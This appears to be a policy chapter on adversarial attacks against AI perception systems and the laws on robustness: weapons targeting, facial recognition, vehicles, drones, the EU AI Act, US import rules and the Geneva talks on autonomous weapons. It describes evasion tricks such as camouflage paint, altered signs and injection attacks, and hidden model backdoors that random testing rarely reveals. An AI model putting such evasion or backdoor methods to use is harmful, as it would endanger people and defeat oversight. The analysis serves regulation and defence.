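An AI-guided weapon that is fooled into hitting the wrong target can kill someone who had no part in the deception, a more serious result than a stranger getting past a phone's face unlock. Camouflage can raise this risk even if nobody tries to direct the weapon at civilians.

Suppose a drone searches an area with one military vehicle and 99 civilian ones. Its detector recognises the military vehicle 90% of the time and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for military ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 military and 0.99 civilian vehicles, so 52% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If new paint on the military vehicle cuts its recognition rate to 30%, the civilian share rises to 77%, because correct detections fall while false alarms continue. An army that responds by making the detector less strict will increase the false alarms.

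Drawing the area on a map can help far more than improving the detector. If half of the 100 vehicles inside it are military, only about 1% of the vehicles the original detector selects are civilian. This protection works only if people know who is inside the area and nobody drives in after it is drawn. Retraining can also create new risks, because a model that has learned to associate white stripes with army trucks might select a civilian lorry with a striped tarpaulin.

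The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties, allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys, a category that includes striped trucks and dummy launchers. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, which it calls perfidy. Fighters who dress as civilians to attack also make both soldiers and software more likely to treat real civilians as enemies.

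A computed pattern could blur this line, for example by making a model label an army truck as an ambulance while any person would still see an army truck. The ban on perfidy concerns deception that invites an enemy's confidence, and its drafters had human enemies in mind. It is not obvious how the ban applies when only software is deceived.

Whatever governments decide in their negotiations on autonomous weapons, those who plan an attack also have a duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. A drone that needs no link can continue through jamming, but nobody can call it off once the link is lost. In Sweden, a pilot stood by with a working connection and could presumably have intervened, but in a war, jamming could cut that connection just when the pilot notices the mistake.

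## Laws and test standards that require resistance to attack

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is one of the few laws that mention adversarial examples by name. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the weapons in the previous section. If a company sells the same camera drone to an army and a police force, the exemption covers only the army's use.

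The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. The duty to withstand attacks, in Article 15, applies only to high-risk systems.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page treats accidents and attacks separately. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings, and makers can use backup systems to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change a system's output or use. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential information.

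The article requires an "appropriate" level of protection but doesn't set a number or specify which test counts. Results can depend on the test: the face-checking model that researchers retrained to resist coloured light, for example, did much better against old attack images than against a new search for colours. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity to which the maker tested the system, but it doesn't prescribe a test either. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks, and European standards bodies are writing the technical details.

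Lawyers and engineers also use some terms differently. Researchers usually count resistance to adversarial examples as robustness, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts it under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines these terms and the difficulty of applying them. Tekeste and colleagues describe robustness as a property of a model, safety as a property of the whole system, and governance as a property of an organisation. They point out that governance rules give no direct technical assurance. A company could follow every required procedure and still sell a model that a new attack defeats.

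The duty applies to the whole system, so makers could add a second sensor or limit the number of attempts instead of trying to make the model itself resist every pattern. Such measures have often held up better in experiments than defences inside the model.

Makers can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms this. But the maker's formal declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover Article 15's requirements, so ordinary software security alone probably isn't enough.

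### Which biometric systems are high-risk

The high-risk list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who he or she claims to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples:

| Use | High-risk as remote identification? |
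|---|---|
| Searching a stadium's camera footage for offenders after an incident | Yes |
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private security camera | Yes |
| Checking people against a list of banned fans as they step up to a stadium entrance | No |
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account | No |
| Controlling staff access to a port or a power facility | No |
| Following a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline | No |

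The list is based mainly on the danger to people's rights, so it is a poor guide to where attacks do the most damage. Using a mask to fool the facial recognition on a power station's door could do far more harm than avoiding recognition in stadium footage, but Article 15 covers only the stadium system. The main attack on remote identification is evasion, and most systems that impostors want to fool, such as bank logins, are outside this part of the list.

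The list has a separate entry for border control, which covers AI systems that detect, recognise or identify people, with an exception for verifying travel documents. The list would therefore cover a camera that searches the queue for wanted people, but probably not an automated gate that only compares travellers with their passports.

### The ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions

Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

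*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the conditions for police to use the exceptions to the ban on real-time identification. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use, but in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by briefly delaying the video.

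Searching recorded footage is allowed but classed as high-risk. Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras. A larger database makes it easier to identify a stranger, however well the software works.

### When the duties apply

The ban already applies, but the EU has postponed the duty to resist attacks. According to the July 2026 amendment, the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late.

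| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time identification by police, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 15 for remote biometric identification and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
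| Existing AI components of the EU's large border and police databases | 31 December 2030 |

A maker that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Private buyers could therefore still receive systems in the 2030s that never had to comply with Article 15.

Newer facial recognition networks are generally harder to fool, but installing one may count as a significant change to the design, and the maker would then have to comply in full. Some companies might put off an improvement for this reason.

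### Attack tests for identity providers

The EU has more specific requirements for some remote identity checks under eIDAS, its law on electronic identification and trust services. The law covers qualified trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and certificates with special legal standing throughout the EU. These providers therefore have to verify who is applying for one.

They have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric testing under rules from ETSI, a European standards body, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face matcher. ETSI's specification for identity checks, TS 119 461, sets the requirements, and laboratories take their methods from other standards:

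- ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks. It defines how to test and which error rates to report, but sets no pass mark.
- CEN/TS 18099, published by the European standards body CEN in 2024, covers injection attacks. A laboratory considers both how the false video gets in, for example through a virtual camera, and what it contains, such as a face swap.

Five routes and six kinds of fake make 30 combinations, so a laboratory that runs 150 attacks can try each one only five times. If one combination works 20% of the time and the others never do, the product has about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5\approx0.33$) of stopping all 150 attacks, even though a criminal who found the weak combination would succeed in about one attempt in five.

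Even so, mandatory tests will probably help. Many vendors already pay for tests against masks but have had less reason to pay for the harder injection tests. The requirement binds qualified providers, so it doesn't automatically cover a bank that checks selfies only to open its own accounts, though the bank may still benefit if it buys the same product.

### Cars, drones and robots

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The AI Act groups cars and civilian drones with other products that already have their own approval rules, and only a few of its articles apply to that group. The Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in these vehicles. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery, which should include many industrial robots, into the same group. New AI requirements for machinery must apply by August 2028.

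Carmakers do have to follow UN Regulation 155, an international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity that took effect in 2021. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It works in four steps:

1. An approval authority checks whether the manufacturer has an adequate system for managing cybersecurity, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
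2. The manufacturer assesses the risks to each vehicle type, including a list of threats in the regulation's annex.
3. It adds protections and tests them, and the authority checks the results before approving the vehicle type.
4. It monitors attacks after the vehicles go on sale and reports to the authority at least once a year.

ISO/SAE 21434, a standard from 2021, describes how engineers can assess the risk of attacks. They identify what an attacker might target, trace how an attack could reach it, and rate the attack's possible harm and feasibility. One method rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. They then combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to reduce the risk, accept it, or avoid it by changing the design.

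A carmaker that applied this method to altered road signs would get mixed ratings. The equipment is cheap, and a sign in a public street gives an attacker almost unlimited opportunity. But the attacker doesn't know the car's AI model, and patterns meant to hide signs mostly failed on production cars. Posters imitating signs deserve a higher rating because they nearly always worked on the two cars tested.

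### Whether a sticker on a sign is a cyberattack

A carmaker may not have to make this assessment. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change any component of the car. The camera records the scene accurately, and the computer runs its software as designed.

There are also good reasons to include the sticker. The definition covers the vehicle's functions, which include reading signs. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider any relevant risk beyond those in the annex. The annex includes false satellite-navigation signals, which, like the sticker, deceive a car without anyone touching it. A laser aimed at a LiDAR is even closer to that example because it sends a false signal into an electronic sensor.

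The text probably means that a manufacturer should assess altered signs once published experiments show that they can affect its cars. But a manufacturer could read it differently, and an authority that accepted that reading could approve the car without any test of altered signs. Even an authority that wanted such a test would have to choose the patterns, distances and speeds itself. Placing traffic cones around a robotaxi is much harder to bring under the text, because the car recognises the cones correctly.

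Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle its surroundings, such as a sign half hidden by snow or faded by the sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. Engineers would use ISO 21448 for graffiti that happens to make the system misread a sign, but they could argue that the same graffiti belongs under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone chose it to cause that error. A sensible company would test both cases together, since the camera image is the same.

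The law can also punish the person who places the sticker. In Britain, interfering with a traffic sign is a serious offence if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Removing a stop sign meets that condition more clearly than adding a small pattern that drivers ignore, and putting a poster on a private fence may not count as interfering with a sign at all.

### Voluntary guidance and later recalls in the United States

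The United States has no general federal law like Article 15 of the EU AI Act. NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning gives companies and agencies shared terms and a list of possible defences, but it is voluntary. A federal agency can make parts of such guidance binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

American vehicle regulation relies less on advance approval than UN Regulation 155 does. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which deals specifically with cybersecurity. In 2022 the road safety regulator NHTSA published best practices recommending that manufacturers consider altered road signs, LiDAR spoofing, camera blinding and false satellite signals. These address altered signs more clearly than Regulation 155 does, but they are not binding. Federal rules that restrict vehicle software from certain countries are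 binding, but they concern who supplied the software, not how well it resists deception.

NHTSA can act if a weakness amounts to a safety defect. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, although no criminal was known to have used the method. A reliable way to make cars ignore stop signs might also lead to a recall, but NHTSA would first have to learn of the problem and decide whether the fault lay in the car or in the altered sign.

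State biometric laws mostly protect people's data. The best-known one, which Illinois passed in 2008, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprints or face scan, and to store the data with reasonable care. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was deliberate. The law doesn't require a fingerprint reader to reject a fake finger, and it doesn't apply to state and local government agencies, including the police.

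General consumer law can fill part of the gap. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. These errors were accidental, but a company that ignored a known way to deceive its system might face a similar case.

### Wrongful arrests

Police forces want facial recognition that identifies people reliably even when they try to avoid being identified. The best-known failures so far are wrongful arrests in which nobody tried to deceive the software. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. Software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a poor picture from a shop's camera, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In late 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for nearly a week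 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

An eyewitness can make such an error worse. A gallery search returns the people who look most like the suspect. If the police then show one of those photographs to a witness, the witness may well choose it because of the same resemblance. The identification partly repeats the original mistake, even though it looks like independent confirmation. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars officers from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows from one.

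Resistance to adversarial examples wouldn't have helped these three people, since nobody had altered an image to implicate them. Better pictures, stricter thresholds, or an officer checking where the suspect had been that day might have helped.

### The British debate

The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, where police use live facial recognition more freely than the Act would allow. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested was a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence. As of June 2026, the Metropolitan Police planned to put fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

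Arrests don't measure accuracy. If $N$ people pass a camera, the watchlist contains $W$ names and the false match rate is $p$, the expected number of false alerts is about

$$NWp .$$

With 470,000 people and a watchlist of 10,000, a rate of one in a million would produce 4,700 false alerts, far more than the number of arrests, while one in a billion would produce about five. The Met appears to use very strict settings, since it counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people were Black, but ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely.

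Searches of recorded images use different software and settings from live cameras. In December 2025 the Home Office published National Physical Laboratory tests of an algorithm that police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A force could therefore make few errors with live cameras and still cause wrongful arrests through searches of recorded images.

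In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition cameras unlawfully, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. Police have since relied on revised policies and general powers. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the Met to halt its deployments until Parliament legislates, citing racial bias and a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. Civil liberties groups quoted in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* call the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate".

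The government consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and replied on 4 November. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a law with specific powers and obligations, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it argues that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

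The Police Reform Bill would apply to police and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The official who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. The new cameras in central London may well be running before Parliament defines them.

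### Who benefits when evasion gets harder

Critics also object that making police cameras harder to fool, even if the system is perfectly accurate, takes away one way for people to avoid being tracked. In early 2019 a man in Romford, east London, covered his face as he walked past a police facial recognition trial. Officers stopped him, an argument followed, and they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Police in England and Wales can also order people to remove face coverings in places where a senior officer has authorised it. Face paint that confuses the software but looks decorative to an officer might not draw such attention.

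The AI Act gives this objection some legal force. From December 2027, makers of new remote identification systems will have to protect them against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their output. Read literally, this covers anyone who paints stripes on their face to avoid recognition, whether a protester or a murderer. The law's main protection for protesters is Article 5, which limits when police may use live facial recognition.

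Police can reasonably reply that a deliberately weak system mostly helps people who prepare, since a fugitive has more reason than an ordinary passer-by to learn which pattern defeats it. Forces might also compensate for evasion by lowering the match threshold, which would increase false alerts for everyone else. But the critics' concern remains, because a government can loosen legal limits after the police already have cameras that are hard to evade.

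Lawmakers could treat impersonation and evasion attacks differently. Everyone on the street benefits if nobody can make the software mistake a stranger for a wanted person, so a law could require strict tests of false matches and impersonation for every system. It could require evasion tests only for systems whose use a court has authorised. The separation wouldn't be complete, because some training methods improve resistance to both kinds of attack.

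Leaving facial recognition software open to attack would give protesters little protection, because even with the best face paint, most models still identified most of the volunteers. For most people, whether the police may put a camera at a protest matters much more.

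## National security rules on foreign vehicles, foreign drones and autonomous weapons

The laws in the previous section treat the attacker as an outsider, but some governments also distrust the manufacturer, or the state that can give it orders. A modern car or drone sends data to its maker's servers and installs the software they send back. A hostile government that controlled those servers could collect video of a naval base or stop every car of one brand at once.

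Testing the perception model can't rule this out. A car accepts an update if the maker has digitally signed it, but a signature proves who sent the software, not what it does. The model that passed a test in March may not be the one running in April. A hidden function could also be there from the start and wait for a trigger, like the backdoors that poisoned training data can create. If the trigger appears in a share $q$ of possible inputs, the chance that $n$ random test inputs reveal it is

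$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If $q$ is one in a trillion, a billion test images would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Inspecting the code is more likely to reveal it, but inspectors would have to repeat the work for every update.

In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong for remote access, driving it into a mine to shield it from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could access the bus remotely for updates and diagnostics, including the battery and power controls, and so could in theory disable it. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter found no misuse of the remote access, and Yutong said it complied with local law and used the data for maintenance. Ruter responded with stricter purchasing requirements and plans to inspect updates before they reach its buses.

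### Connected vehicles linked to China and Russia

The United States has chosen to judge vehicles by who makes them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025 because China or Russia might compel companies to share data or allow remote access. The rule covers two kinds of technology: the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, such as a cellular modem, and the software of automated driving systems. It takes effect in stages:

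- From model year 2027, carmakers may not import or sell cars that contain covered software from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. Carmakers with such ties may not sell new connected cars in the United States at all, even if they build them there, as BIS explains.
- From model year 2030, importers may not bring in connection hardware from such companies. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

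The rule also bars carmakers with such ties from running commercial services with self-driving cars, according to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports, sales of connected vehicles*. A Chinese robotaxi company therefore can't avoid the sales ban by keeping its cars instead of selling them.

Enforcement relies heavily on importers and manufacturers declaring to BIS each year that they comply. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes three general exemptions in *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*. They cover cars imported for testing, display or repair, cars that will be exported again, and products on a registry of approved suppliers. The rule also exempts older software if no company with Chinese or Russian ties has maintained or changed it since 17 March 2026.

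The rule applies only to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a bus like the one in Oslo. It also excludes LiDAR sensors and driver-assistance software that keeps a person in charge, unless these are part of the car's outside connection.

The restrictions also affect American brands. Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, which had been on sale for years (AsiaOne, 2026, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*). Legislation proposed in July would add ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). By 4 December, lawmakers from both parties had agreed on a draft law that would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia,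 Iran or North Korea. The draft had not yet become law, but it would take effect in phases from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

China is moving the opposite way on remote access, and will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). These functions would help a regulator investigate crashes, but they also worry the US government. The Chinese government has had the same worry about American cars, and barred Teslas from some military sites in 2021.

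### Foreign-made drones and robots

The US restricts drones through radio licensing. Almost every device that emits radio signals needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell it. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and products on the list can't get approval.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
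| December 2025 | The FCC puts all foreign-made drones and their critical components on the list, which blocks new models |
| Within two weeks | It exempts drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those that count as American products |
| June 2026 | It exempts simple toy drones |
| July 2026 | It extends earlier exemptions to January 2028, adds advanced mobile robots to the list, and proposes limits on drones it has already approved |
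| Late October 2026 | Permanent rules for already approved equipment are still pending |

The list targets China in practice, but its wording covers every foreign country. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), even a drone designed in the United States counts as foreign if it is assembled abroad. The robot category includes mobile, networked machines that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and navigate at least partly by themselves, but excludes fixed industrial robots.

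Makers can apply for an individual exemption, but they must commit to moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. That condition serves industrial policy at least as much as security, because moving production doesn't change who writes the software or runs the servers.

The proposals of July 2026 go further. One would stop imports and marketing of approved drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying theirs, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) reports that another covers "military-grade" drones, including those that fly in swarms or have infrared technology. In *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, Popa (2026) writes that drones from DJI, the Chinese market leader, could be pulled from shops if they carry LiDAR, thermal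 cameras or spraying equipment. Police and rescue teams use thermal cameras to find people at night, and a distance sensor such as LiDAR could also help a tracking drone resist the patterned umbrella.

### Proven flaws and suspected intent

Researchers have found serious flaws in Chinese-made drones and robots. In 2023, Nico Schiller and colleagues in Germany reported 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones. Attackers could trigger 14 of them through the operator's phone and crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed the flaws. The team also showed that the drones broadcast the operator's location without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could find the operator.

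In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone with the key could control robots that were online and view their cameras. The researchers called the service a backdoor, while Unitree called it a security vulnerability, said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and shut the service down. Later that year, the pair found a wireless flaw in newer Unitree robots that could let one compromised robot infect others nearby. The security company Alias Robotics reported separately that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

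These findings prove that the products were insecure and, in the G1's case, that data left the robot without notice, but not that Beijing ordered any of it. Careless design explains most of the flaws just as well, and researchers have also taken control of an American Jeep over the internet. But a maker's intent can change after the sale, and even one with an honest record could receive a secret order. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Accidental flaws are dangerous too, because any government's hackers could exploit them.

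The public evidence on DJI is mixed. In September 2025, a US judge upheld the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company because of its contribution to China's defence industry, but did not accept the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled it. Congress had ordered a security audit of DJI in December 2024, and the company repeatedly asked for it to start. A year later, the government had still not published an audit when the FCC listed foreign drones. DJI sued in February 2026. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* covers the company's reaction to the July proposal. DJI points out that it stopped letting American users upload flight records to its servers in 2024.

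The FCC took a more selective approach when it exempted toy drones, after the Pentagon found that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" lack the range, sensors and data storage of ordinary drones (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). The same reasoning could allow a more capable drone that stores its data locally and accepts updates only through a server the buyer controls. The buyer would still have to check that the drone had no other connection.

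### What police forces pay

In 2023, Florida imposed a faster ban, which stopped its public agencies from using Chinese drones and grounded equipment worth an estimated $200 million. The state set aside $25 million for replacements. An Orlando police sergeant told state senators that his force had seen no failures in five years with its Chinese drones, but five failures in 18 months with approved drones. This is weak evidence about reliability because it comes from one force and doesn't include the number of flights. Reliability also matters for safety, since a drone could fail over a crowd.

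The FCC's rules let forces keep flying the drones they already own, so the burden is spread over time. Forces will find it harder to replace lost drones with newer models, and prices may rise as competition falls. American drones also depend on foreign parts. After China imposed sanctions on the US maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone.

### The Pentagon's rules for its own weapons

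Import rules don't establish whether a country's own weapons can be deceived. The US Defense Department's main policy on this is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems, such as human-supervised defences of ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

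The directive's testing requirements are unusually relevant to deception. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes. Developers must also retest a system after its software changes, including through machine learning.

The word "adaptive" matters because a weapon that recognised last year's decoys could still be fooled by new ones, as the retrained face-checking model was by new colours. A serious test therefore needs a team that studies the weapon and invents new tricks. But the directive sets no pass mark, and the Pentagon decides which countermeasures are realistic. It rarely publishes such results, and in 2025 it cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. The directive is also internal policy,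 which a later government can change without a vote.

### The compromise in Geneva

International rules have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They will decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

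Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports much wider support, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting or "open to" negotiating one, so fewer may firmly support it. The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority can't overrule a single objector.

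The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing law is enough and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Its delegate also said in September that autonomous weapons have military and humanitarian advantages, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey opposed using the expert group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Britain and China welcomed the group's report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept, without committing to a treaty.

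*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, while campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has to write an instrument instead of only discussing one, but a government that dislikes the result can still insist that it remain voluntary.

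### Whether any rule requires tests against deception

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to addressing attempts to deceive autonomous weapons, but it binds only the US military. *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), said that states should test weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use. It did not mention decoys, spoofing or camouflage. It used the word "countermeasures" only in a passage that would let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and for developing defences against them.

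By July 2026, the draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for target selection that is adequately predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep those requirements. A realistic environment arguably includes an enemy who uses decoys, but a state could read the phrase as covering only weather, terrain and worn sensors. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, so the July wording can't be taken as final.

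Stop Killer Robots has cautioned against testing based on realistic simulations. A simulation can exaggerate an attack, as happened with face paint, but it would be more dangerous to underestimate the threat because the simulation left out a trick the enemy later invents.

The drafts could also restrict easily deceived weapons indirectly. The December text would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. A commander who knew that a coat of paint could redirect a drone towards civilian lorries would have trouble meeting that condition. But a commander whose army had never tested for this might sincerely believe the drone was predictable. Without a duty to test, the prohibition gives armies little reason to look for such weaknesses.

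The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. That restriction would exclude a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed. A dummy tank could still attract a drone under these limits, but a drone that looks only for tanks has fewer civilian objects to mistake for its target.

Many of the weapons now in use may fall outside these rules. The December draft covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Swedish drone that ranked its own targets would probably qualify, even though people drew its map. A drone that locks on to a vehicle chosen by its pilot probably would not, although a decoy or a painted truck can also mislead its tracker during the final approach. When the group meets in 2027, it could adopt the US directive's wording on testing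 against adaptive adversaries. The United States would find it hard to call that test impractical because it already requires it of its own forces, but it could still object to making the test binding.
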